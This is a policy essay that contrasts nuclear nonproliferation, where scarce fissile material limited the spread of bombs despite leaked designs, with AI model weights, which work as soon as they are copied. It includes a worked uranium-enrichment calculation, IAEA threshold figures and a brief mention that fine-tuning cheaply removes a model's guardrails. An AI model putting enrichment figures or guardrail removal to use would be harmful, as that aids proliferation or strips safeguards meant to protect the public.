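# Material chokepoints in nuclear nonproliferation and the lack of one for AI weights

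## What does a bomb need that an AI model does not?

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states and groups that do not have them. Much of this work concerns highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because a nuclear explosion requires one or the other. Both are hard to make, and inspectors can weigh and seal them and check the amounts against records. Knowledge of how to build a bomb has been harder to contain. Soviet spies carried designs out of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, before the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan.

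In recent years, writers on AI policy have compared this history with the problem of protecting trained AI models. The valuable part of a model is a file of numbers, which anyone with access can copy. Whoever steals it can run the model as soon as they load it onto suitable computers, while a stolen bomb design can't become a weapon until its holder finds uranium. If that contrast is right, the people who guard AI models depend on secrecy far more than the people who guarded the bomb did.

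### The parts of a bomb

Building a nuclear weapon requires a design, fissile material and engineering skill. The design specifies the device's dimensions, materials and timing. Engineers need skill to machine the metal, shape the explosives and make the assembly work. Part of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice rather than from documents.

A bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium of a grade that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Neither material can be mined ready for use. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most reactors and about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a state has to extract it chemically from the spent fuel. Klyman and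 Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. This creates a fairly clear line between civil and military nuclear programmes, and they find no such line in AI.

Fissile material is a chokepoint, meaning an input that a product needs and few suppliers control, so withholding it stops or delays the product. AI has chokepoints too, further up its supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export restrictions on those machines are already in force.

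### The parts of a working model

Making an AI model takes much more than running one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer needs to make one: data, algorithms, computing power and people who know how to combine them. During training, large numbers of specialised chips process the data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models (those whose developers have published the weights for download), says that weights "capture what the model has learned".

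A model's training compute is the computing power used to make it. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to a figure Ansari cites. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times as many. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field.

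Running a trained model takes its weights, some chips, and software to load the weights onto the chips. Sastry and colleagues note that running a model, called inference, takes much less compute than training it. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers to keep patient records in the building pays only for inference, because the developer has already paid for the training. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observes that users can run such models on a local machine or on rented cloud computers, which makes misuse harder to monitor than when users reach the model through its developer.

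In that last arrangement, called hosted access, the model runs on its owner's computers and people send it requests, as they do with ChatGPT. The owner can monitor or refuse those requests and cut users off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places models on a spectrum, from those that only the company's own staff can use, through hosted access, to those whose weights, data and code are all published. It puts the critical boundary where the weights become public, because the developer can no longer intervene after that.

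Weights can leave a developer's control through a release, in which the developer publishes them, or a leak, in which someone steals them or shares them without permission. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that, according to NTIA, exists to evade control by any single party. In March 2023, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the leaked weights of LLaMA, a model Meta had meant for approved researchers.

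Nobody can undo either event because, as the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* explains, no one can withdraw all the copies or make sure that they all receive safety updates. Klyman and Piliero describe guardrails (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do for a user) as easy and cheap to remove by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples.

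A developer's checks therefore have to come before publication. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines describes how it released its model Inkling. The company ran its own evaluations, brought in four outside organisations, and fine-tuned the model to find out the worst it could do. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose.

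### The argument in four premises

In a paper that mostly argues for controlling AI chips, Sastry and colleagues include an appendix comparing chips with uranium, on the whole favourably. But they concede that there are "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". Information about bomb design is also easy to copy, they reason, but the historical cases suggest that having it is often not enough to get a bomb. A hostile group with the scientific literature therefore does not seriously threaten the nuclear regime. Published weights do threaten a regime built on chips, because a person with moderate expertise in machine learning can use them without the computing power needed to train the model.

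With the history filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nuclear secrets leaked.
2. Few bombs followed, because fissile material stayed scarce.
3. A copy of the weights confers the capability directly, at almost no cost.
4. Secrecy about weights must therefore do alone what two barriers, secrecy and scarce material, did for the bomb.

Even if the secrets leaked and few bombs followed, the "because" in premise 2 is open to doubt. Perhaps most governments did not want a bomb, or their allies talked them out of it. Premise 3 depends on what "the capability" means, since having a model and being able to do harm with it may be different things. Premise 4 follows from the other three only if someone with the weights faces no other physical obstacle to doing harm. The most obvious possible obstacle is getting the chips needed for inference.

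Muth (2025), in *Open-Source Nukes*, defends the strongest form of premise 2, but only for the nuclear case. Muth argues that the most important safeguard is the natural scarcity and careful custody of fissile material, not secrecy about how to build a weapon, and presents this as a minority view. The argument also bears on the wording of premise 4, because if secrecy never did much to stop the spread of the bomb, then the only working barrier was the material one, which AI weights lack.

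*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) compared AI with nuclear science before Sastry and colleagues published. It treats biology as a closer parallel to language models and identifies scarcity as the biggest difference between them and nuclear science. Uranium and plutonium are rare and international bodies monitor them, while language models are either open or increasingly easy for companies and even single researchers to build. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the same point in one sentence, saying that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once their weights become available.

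Klyman and Piliero add that reactors, nuclear fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border, and that few states have them to send. Private firms do most AI development. They built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two.

Others have made shorter versions of this argument in public. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School rejects a common defence of open weights, that publishing program code has made ordinary software more secure. He replies, "We didn't do that with nuclear weapons," in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, called releasing large models' weights "crazy" in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, because other people can then fine-tune them. His reason is close to premise 3, without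 the nuclear history.

People who accept this contrast recommend different policies. Sastry and colleagues want strong cybersecurity, and rules in place before capable weights become widely available. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, grants that open weights bring benefits but calls it irresponsible to release any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Klyman and Piliero think containment will mostly fail and would focus on norms of behaviour, such as a joint American and Chinese promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but holds that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

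*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works repeatedly cite the difference between software and physical material as a reason not to copy nuclear institutions, and several propose controlling chips instead. Hatz thinks the comparison still has value despite such differences, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

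### Blueprint, material or device

Much of the disagreement comes from what people compare weights to. Some compare them to a blueprint, some to a stock of material and some to a finished device, and the case for secrecy depends on the comparison.

If weights are like a blueprint, a leak of weights resembles the leaks in premise 1, and the nuclear record is reassuring because whoever gets the file still has to do the hard part. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter gives some support to this reading for chemical and biological weapons. Design information may not be the highest barrier to making one, since somebody still needs expertise and laboratory equipment to produce the agent. On this view, premise 3 is false for such weapons and premise 4 does not follow. Secrecy is still worth having, but other obstacles remain if it fails.

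The blueprint could also be the recipe for making a model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the word that way in *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness, where "blueprints" are algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs behind new models. A rival who steals them must still find the chips and pay for the training, much as a state with a bomb design must still find uranium. If the recipe is the blueprint, the weights must correspond to a later stage in making the bomb.

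Sastry and colleagues compare a trained AI model to enriched uranium in a diagram with two rows. In one, uranium ore becomes yellowcake, a concentrate, and enrichment turns that into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In the other, raw materials become chips, and training on the chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. They call the match inexact because a chip is where the process happens, so it has more in common with a centrifuge than with uranium. They also note that enriched uranium has a narrower set of uses than a capable model.

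A thief of weights is like a thief of weapons-grade uranium, who has skipped the longest and most expensive step but has not finished. The natural policy is to hold the stock in few places, guard it and keep accounts. Accounts work less well for weights, because an audit can find that ten kilograms of uranium are missing, but a company whose weights are copied still has the original. Stolen uranium is also enough for only a certain number of bombs, while one set of stolen weights can be copied for any number of people.

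The device comparison leaves the least room for other barriers. Aschenbrenner describes a model as just a large file of numbers on a server, and likens its theft to the Nazis getting "an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos". Under this comparison, a thief has nothing left to build, so premise 3 holds in full and security must be as tight as for actual weapons. Aschenbrenner therefore proposes that models be both trained and run in data centres that are cut off from outside networks and physically protected as well as the most secure military bases.

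But that essay's comparison is about future systems. Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without the recipe behind it would not help China much, and that protecting algorithmic secrets was arguably more urgent at the time. The comparison is also imperfect. A bomb goes off once, whereas someone who steals a model can run it many times and copy it again. But running the model takes a continuing supply of chips and electricity, which a bomb does not need.

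The answer may depend on what the model is used for. If a model helps someone grow a pathogen, it is closer to a blueprint, because it supplies instructions and the person still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it. If the same model can also break into computer networks, it is closer to a device for that purpose, because it can do the damage itself on chips that the attacker owns or rents.

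## What did leaked nuclear secrets give those who got them?

Premise 1 of the argument, that nuclear secrets leaked, is true. The US government even published some of them. But the contrast with AI weights holds only if the people who got the secrets gained fairly little from them, and that depends on what leaked. Some leaks concerned the design of the bomb, and others concerned the machines that make its fissile material.

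### What the United States published

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report named the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and explained the basic physics of the bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the text as "a very delicate game" between openness and secrecy.

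The report set out what scientists and journalists could now discuss, and warned that anyone who disclosed more could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who writes on arms control, explains in the Princeton Alumni Weekly that officials thought they could not keep secret the basic science or the general nature of the huge plants that made the material. Other countries found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. The Soviet Union translated it into Russian and printed many copies.

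Leaked secrets probably spared newcomers some wrong turns, but the bombing of Hiroshima disclosed more by showing that an atomic bomb could work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb went off, and that the world's scientists learned more from this than they could have from anything else. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes the remark and calls the fact that a bomb is possible the most important nuclear secret of all.

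### Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 and spied for the Soviet Union. He supplied a sketch of the American plutonium bomb with its components and important dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on the historian David Holloway's book about the Soviet programme. The first Soviet bomb followed that design. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway recalls that the bomb's chief designer, Yulii Khariton, told him they copied the American device because they were under pressure to be quick.

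Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, and the Soviet test came in August 1949. For most of those four years, the Soviet Union had a working design but no fissile material to build it with.

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. Groves had quietly bought 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo, according to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Soviet prospectors found large deposits in their zone of Germany only in 1946. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, about half of them mining uranium or searching for it. Even after they had the ore, the engineers had to shut down their first plutonium-producing reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, had originally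 promised a bomb for 1947.

Most estimates of the time espionage saved range from six months to two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts a conversation in which Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet programme, said it saved one or two years at most, and that the reactors, plutonium and conventional explosives all had to come from Soviet factories. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Carnegie Quarterly implies a slightly larger figure, reporting that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence.

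These figures may not be independent, and all of them are guesses about what would have happened without the leaks. Alex Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to quantify because Soviet scientists redid the work themselves. In a reply to a reader of Wellerstein (2015), *Why spy?*, he adds that making the fissile material is most of the work of making a bomb.

One lucky find of material helped the Soviet programme something like as much as the best-known act of espionage of the century. In May 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town and shipped it to the Soviet Union. Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, though a year saved on one reactor is not the same as a year saved on the whole bomb.

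Fuchs's information saved so little partly because its readers did not need all of it and did not trust it. Soviet physicists had already estimated the critical mass of a uranium bomb before Germany invaded in 1941. When a British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow that October, the leadership did nothing with it, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Kurchatov also had to hide the source from his own staff, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and they did the research again. Someone who steals an AI model has less reason to distrust it, because they can quickly test whether it works by running it.

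The American monopoly still ended sooner than officials expected. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Many physicists came closer, guessing about five years from the end of the war. Gordin argues that Groves correctly identified the main Soviet obstacles, which were a lack of uranium and ruined industry. But Groves did not account for Stalin's power to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. He also overestimated his control of the uranium supply. Uranium had seemed rare because few people had looked for it, and governments found plenty once they searched.

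### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s a good library held much of the information a bomb designer needed. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American centres for nuclear weapons design, began testing how far a newcomer could get using open sources. The test took its name from the "Nth country problem", analysts' term at the time for the question of which states would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has gathered what the US government has released about the test.

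Livermore chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations." They could use only unclassified publications, unclassified technical help and the laboratory's computers. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that nobody could give them hints through their reactions. They still needed security clearances, because the Atomic Energy Act made any design secret as soon as they thought of it.

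The laboratory had expected the work to take one year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after three man-years of work according to the project's summary. The design was never built, but it went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Only after the two designers' last briefing at Livermore did James Frank, a veteran of the laboratory, tell them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Outsiders cannot easily check how the reviewers reached that judgement, because the Energy Department still withholds the conclusions and most of the technical appendices.

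The three physicists were well placed to succeed. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they started with twenty years of published work on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics, and with the knowledge that a bomb was possible. Even so, their result sets a rough ceiling on what a stolen design was worth by the mid-1960s, because a state with a few good physicists could do without one if it was willing to wait about three years.

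The same study estimated that the rest of the programme, a reactor and the plants to process its fuel, would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The design team never had more than three people. When Dobson and Selden toured Washington to brief officials, they had a bomb design, but a country using it would still have had to obtain the plutonium.

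### Skill that documents do not carry

Frank did not think documents alone were enough, even for a country with plutonium. He recalled that many people after the war believed someone could pass on the secret of the bomb in a few pages. He said most technical people would find it much harder to pass on knowledge and understanding.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) turned this into a general argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*), from tacit knowledge, which is lost when the people who have it die unless they have trained successors. They conclude that if every weapons laboratory closed and its designers died, the world would to some extent have uninvented the bomb, and anyone who wanted it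 back would have to repeat something like the original invention.

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, gives a shorter version of their evidence. Manhattan Project physicists expected design to be the easy part, and Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its job would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. The Soviet Union took slightly longer than the United States to build a bomb, even though it had Fuchs's description of the American one. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer simulations did not replace human judgement, and that only a few dozen people in the country had full experience of weapon design.

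The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because a uranium shortage and reactor trouble account for much of the four years. Livermore's beginning is a cleaner case. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the new laboratory opened in 1952 with access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge and no shortage of material. Its first two tests failed, and after one of them the tower that held the device was still standing. It is still not a pure test of copying, because the Livermore designers had deliberately tried something different from the Los Alamos weapons.

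Dennis also discusses press reports that China gave Pakistan both blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks this help did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. If that is right, it is the best evidence in the nuclear record that learning to build a bomb is a barrier of its own, separate from secrecy and material. It is hard to be sure, because Pakistan had diplomatic reasons to delay its first test until 1998 and may have been able to build a weapon earlier.

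Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but does not stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, and that South Africa to some extent did so.

The barrier can also shrink. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first it worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Later, companies built the skill into a machine, and buyers only had to learn to use it.

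### Centrifuges and the Khan network

None of this addresses the harder problem of getting fissile material. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) call producing it the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. But people can also steal the knowledge of how to produce it.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast in a cylinder, so the heavier atoms drift outward and the gas nearer the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Enrichment plants link many centrifuges together. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres, while a centrifuge plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, according to a passage by the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

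The centrifuge design that spread around the world left the Soviet Union in the memory of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer. The Soviets had captured him and put him to work on enrichment, and he left in 1956. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts that he realised at a conference the next year how far ahead of the West his Soviet team had been, and that he then patented the machine. He then rebuilt it at the University of Virginia, where he described it in a 1960 report that outsiders could obtain. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands later pooled their centrifuge work in the Urenco consortium.

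According to David Albright's history of the affair, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in May 1972 with a contractor to the Dutch part of that consortium. After India's nuclear test of 1974, Khan stole centrifuge drawings and took them to Pakistan, where he led the enrichment programme. Pakistan made highly enriched uranium, and from the late 1980s Khan and his suppliers sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

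Those three customers had very different results. Iran kept its programme largely secret until 2002. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade, although not with Khan's original machines alone. North Korea was already making plutonium in its own reactor and used plutonium in its first test in 2006. The centrifuges gave it a second source of material, and in 2010 it showed visiting Americans a plant full of them.

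Libya bought the most complete package and got nothing from it. The network offered it a whole system for making weapons, and Libya also received drawings of a bomb. In 2003 the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and by the end of the year the government had given up the programme. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used what Khan was selling, and notes that Muammar Gaddafi had also bought Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate.

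Pakistan is the clearest case against the comforting reading of premise 1, because it used stolen information to make the material that leaked information was not supposed to supply. But this shows only that the theft helped. How much time the drawings saved depends on how quickly Pakistan could have built centrifuges without them, and specialists disagree about that.

### Theft or ordinary engineering?

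One school holds that technically weak states get the bomb mainly through illicit help from other governments or the black market. On this view, the Khan network was a disaster that better security at Urenco could have prevented, and export controls deserve most of the nonproliferation effort. At an event the Wilson Center describes, Albright argued that a state needs certain industrial materials as well as drawings, and has to buy them without arousing suspicion. His example was Iraq, which turned to a German company for help.

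By contrast, Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly all states could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Fourteen countries did so with "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). Australia's programme started with two engineers. Kemp argues that the requirements stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing improved, so that engineering that was state of the art in the 1950s was commonplace by the 1980s.

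If Kemp is right, Khan's theft helped Pakistan do sooner what it could have done anyway. An early study by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, similarly found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* reports this finding and notes that Pakistan and Iran later took the quicker route.

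Kemp and Albright may also be talking about different machines. Kemp's claim concerns a simple, slow centrifuge. Khan stole designs from a commercial consortium that wanted efficiency, and later models used special steels and precise parts that few firms could make. A state that copied such designs had to buy materials and parts abroad, where intelligence agencies could notice the purchases. In that respect, the stolen drawings may have made Khan's customers easier to catch than engineers working from Zippe's report would have been.

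Kemp thinks running a research programme is still hard. In MIT News' *3 Questions* he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their political and bureaucratic institutions. Libya fits his account well because it had the drawings and parts but lacked the organisation. Pakistan and Iran had both foreign help and competent engineers, so we can't tell how they would have done without the help. Kemp's "nearly all states" is also an extrapolation, because the countries in his sample had all chosen to try, and a government that expects to fail may never start.

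Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, welcomed Kemp's article but doubted that it would end the argument. In LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he writes that the question has divided the American nuclear community since 1945. Kemp's political conclusion is that governments should worry less about technology and more about why states want the bomb. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built weapons. Scarce material cannot be the whole reason they didn't, which adds to the doubt about the "because" in premise 2.

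### Secrecy or custody

Muth concludes from the spread of knowledge that secrecy about basic bomb designs is futile. He trusts custody of material more than secrecy, and thinks governments should publish safe, tested designs for relatively low-yield fission weapons.

Muth's reason is safety. A state determined to have a bomb will experiment, and prohibition pushes the experiments into hidden laboratories and underground test sites, sometimes near towns. A proven design would make many of those experiments unnecessary. Muth compares this to Volvo's 1959 decision to let every carmaker use its three-point seatbelt, so other firms didn't have to develop their own, inferior versions.

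Fuchs's drawings saved the Soviet Union perhaps a year or two, and Dobson and Selden worked out a design without any. The remaining secrecy may still be useful, though. Wellerstein explains that the better-informed generals, including Groves, never expected secrecy to keep the bomb from other countries permanently. They wanted to make it slower and more expensive to build, and they valued the delay. Publishing a tested design would shorten that delay. It might also help a terrorist group more than a state, because a group that stole material would have no weapons laboratory. Decades later, Selden thought that a terrorist bomb was possible if the group had real technical skill and a lot of resources.

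Muth's case is weaker on enrichment. He writes that knowledge spreads every year while uranium becomes neither more common nor "meaningfully easier to enrich". Kemp's history contradicts the claim about enrichment, at least for the decades in which the centrifuge replaced the giant plants of the 1940s. Muth proposes releasing weapon designs rather than centrifuge designs, and the difference matters a great deal because a centrifuge design helps a state produce the enriched uranium.

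The nuclear record on bomb design is about as reassuring as the argument needs, because those who got the leaked secrets still had nearly all of the expensive work ahead of them. The record on enrichment is less reassuring. The leak did nothing for Libya, but it helped Pakistan build a bomb and Iran come close to weapons-grade uranium, even if both could have got there more slowly without it. Fissile material was scarce partly because few people knew how to make it, and that knowledge could leak too. Secrecy and scarce material were therefore less separate as barriers than premise 4 assumes.

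## How does the need for fissile material limit who can build a bomb?

Anyone who wants a bomb, however good their design, has to make, buy or steal highly enriched uranium or plutonium. According to Premise 2, this is why few bombs followed the leaks. Nobody disputes that a bomb needs this material, but whether that need explains why only nine states have nuclear weapons is a historical question, and the answer differs between governments and terrorist groups.

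### Two routes to the material

A state can get fissile material by enriching uranium or by making plutonium in a reactor. Enrichment is hard, the physicist and former White House science adviser John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, because uranium-235 reacts chemically almost exactly like uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest of natural uranium. A plant therefore has to separate the two using the tiny difference in their mass.

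When uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 over the following days. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, which is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But spent fuel is so radioactive that operators need heavy shielding and remote handling. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous, and harder to hide than enrichment.

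New nuclear states have used both routes. Pakistan and South Africa started with enriched uranium, while India, Israel and North Korea started with plutonium. Blocking one route leaves the other open, although few states can take both. Iran, for example, has reactors but no reprocessing plant. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power station at Bushehr and takes back the spent fuel, so for now enrichment is Iran's only way to make bomb material by itself.

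### How much work enrichment takes

Engineers measure the work of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). The number of units depends only on the amounts of uranium going in and coming out and their uranium-235 concentrations, so a wartime plant and a modern one need the same number for the same job. The formula fits on a few lines, though Holdren calls it "quite complicated and opaque" and refers readers to an online calculator.

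Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of uranium feed into P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of leftovers, called tails. The fractions of uranium-235 in the three are f, p and t. Because no uranium disappears along the way,

F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)  and  T = F − P

The separative work is then

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f),  where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to either pure isotope. The formula therefore compares how well sorted the uranium is at the end with how well sorted it was at the start.

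A plant has to process about six tonnes of natural uranium to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90%, assuming the natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235 and the tails contain 0.3%. The product weighs 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 kg and, as metal, has a volume of about a litre and a half. The feed is 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.007 − 0.003), or about 6,230 kg, and the tails weigh about 6,200 kg. The value function V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.885 for the feed. Multiplying each value by the corresponding weight, then subtracting the feed's result from the sum of the other two, gives 49 + 35,790 − 30,432, or about 5,400 separative work units (SWU).

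Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove 860 of the other atoms to reach 5%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, because 7 is 5% of 140. It then has to remove only about 132 more to reach 90%. The SWU formula gives a similar answer. Someone who starts with about 530 kg of 5% fuel needs roughly 1,540 SWU to reach 90%, compared with 5,400 starting from natural uranium, so 71% of the work is already done. Holdren gets the same share for a target of 93%, and finds that 97% of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%.

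This makes the line between civil and military programmes less clear than Klyman and Piliero suggest, at least for a country that enriches its own fuel. By Holdren's figures, one large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, 27 times the amount in the example. A plant that can fuel one such reactor could also make material for a sizeable arsenal. Holdren puts Iran's total enrichment capacity before the 2025 attacks at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, which was too little to fuel Bushehr but many times what a first bomb takes.

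An enrichment plant is also cheap to run, though getting one that works is expensive and difficult. Modern centrifuges use 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so at American industrial prices the electricity for 5,400 SWU would cost between $54,000 and $81,000.

### What the first material cost

The Manhattan Project paid for its plants before anyone knew which method of producing fissile material would work. *The New World* (1962), the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission's origins by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, puts the project's spending through 1945 at about $1.89 billion. Oak Ridge, which enriched the uranium, took $1.19 billion, or 63%. Hanford, which made the plutonium, took $390 million, or 21%. Los Alamos, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs, took $74 million, or about 4%.

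More than four-fifths of the money therefore went to the two sites that made fissile material. This is the best single number in support of premise 2, although it overstates what a later programme would have to spend on material. General Groves's engineers built three kinds of enrichment plant in case some failed, but a newcomer with a centrifuge design needs only one plant. Oak Ridge also had a pilot reactor, so not all of its spending was on enrichment. Even after any plausible correction, the material would still cost more than the design.

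### Why inspectors can keep track of it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

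Critics have long said these amounts are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and in 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, argued that a competent designer could use far less than the IAEA assumed. The IAEA's figures include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, which makes them more reasonable for a first bomb than for later ones. The dispute matters because the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. If the true threshold is much lower, a state could divert enough for a bomb without reaching that amount.

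An agency can set a goal like this only because of how fissile material is measured, produced and used. Inspectors can weigh it and measure its enrichment, so a shortfall shows up in the accounts. Producing it takes large industrial plants that process tonnes of uranium. Each weapon needs its own supply, so a state that has made enough for one bomb must produce more to build a second.

The plants are also fairly easy to detect, though reactors are easier to detect than enrichment plants. The IAEA has no inspectors in North Korea, but in June 2025 its head, Rafael Grossi, still reported that the country's small reactor at Yongbyon was probably running and that workers had probably started reprocessing fuel again. UN News (2025) also quotes Grossi on a new building with "similarities to the Kangson enrichment site". The evidence there is much weaker, because satellites can see the heat from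 an operating reactor, whereas a building full of centrifuges looks like an ordinary building.

IAEA safeguards routinely use these properties to keep track of nuclear material. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states other than the five that tested a bomb before 1967 promise not to acquire one and to put all their nuclear material under inspection. Each state declares its facilities and reports how much material each one holds. Inspectors then visit to check the figures, take samples, and install seals and cameras that show whether anyone has touched the material between visits. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and if the record is broken, inspectors may have to measure everything again.

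Plants that handle material in bulk can never account for it exactly. If a large reprocessing plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can measure this to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors rely on cameras and other checks to compensate for this uncertainty.

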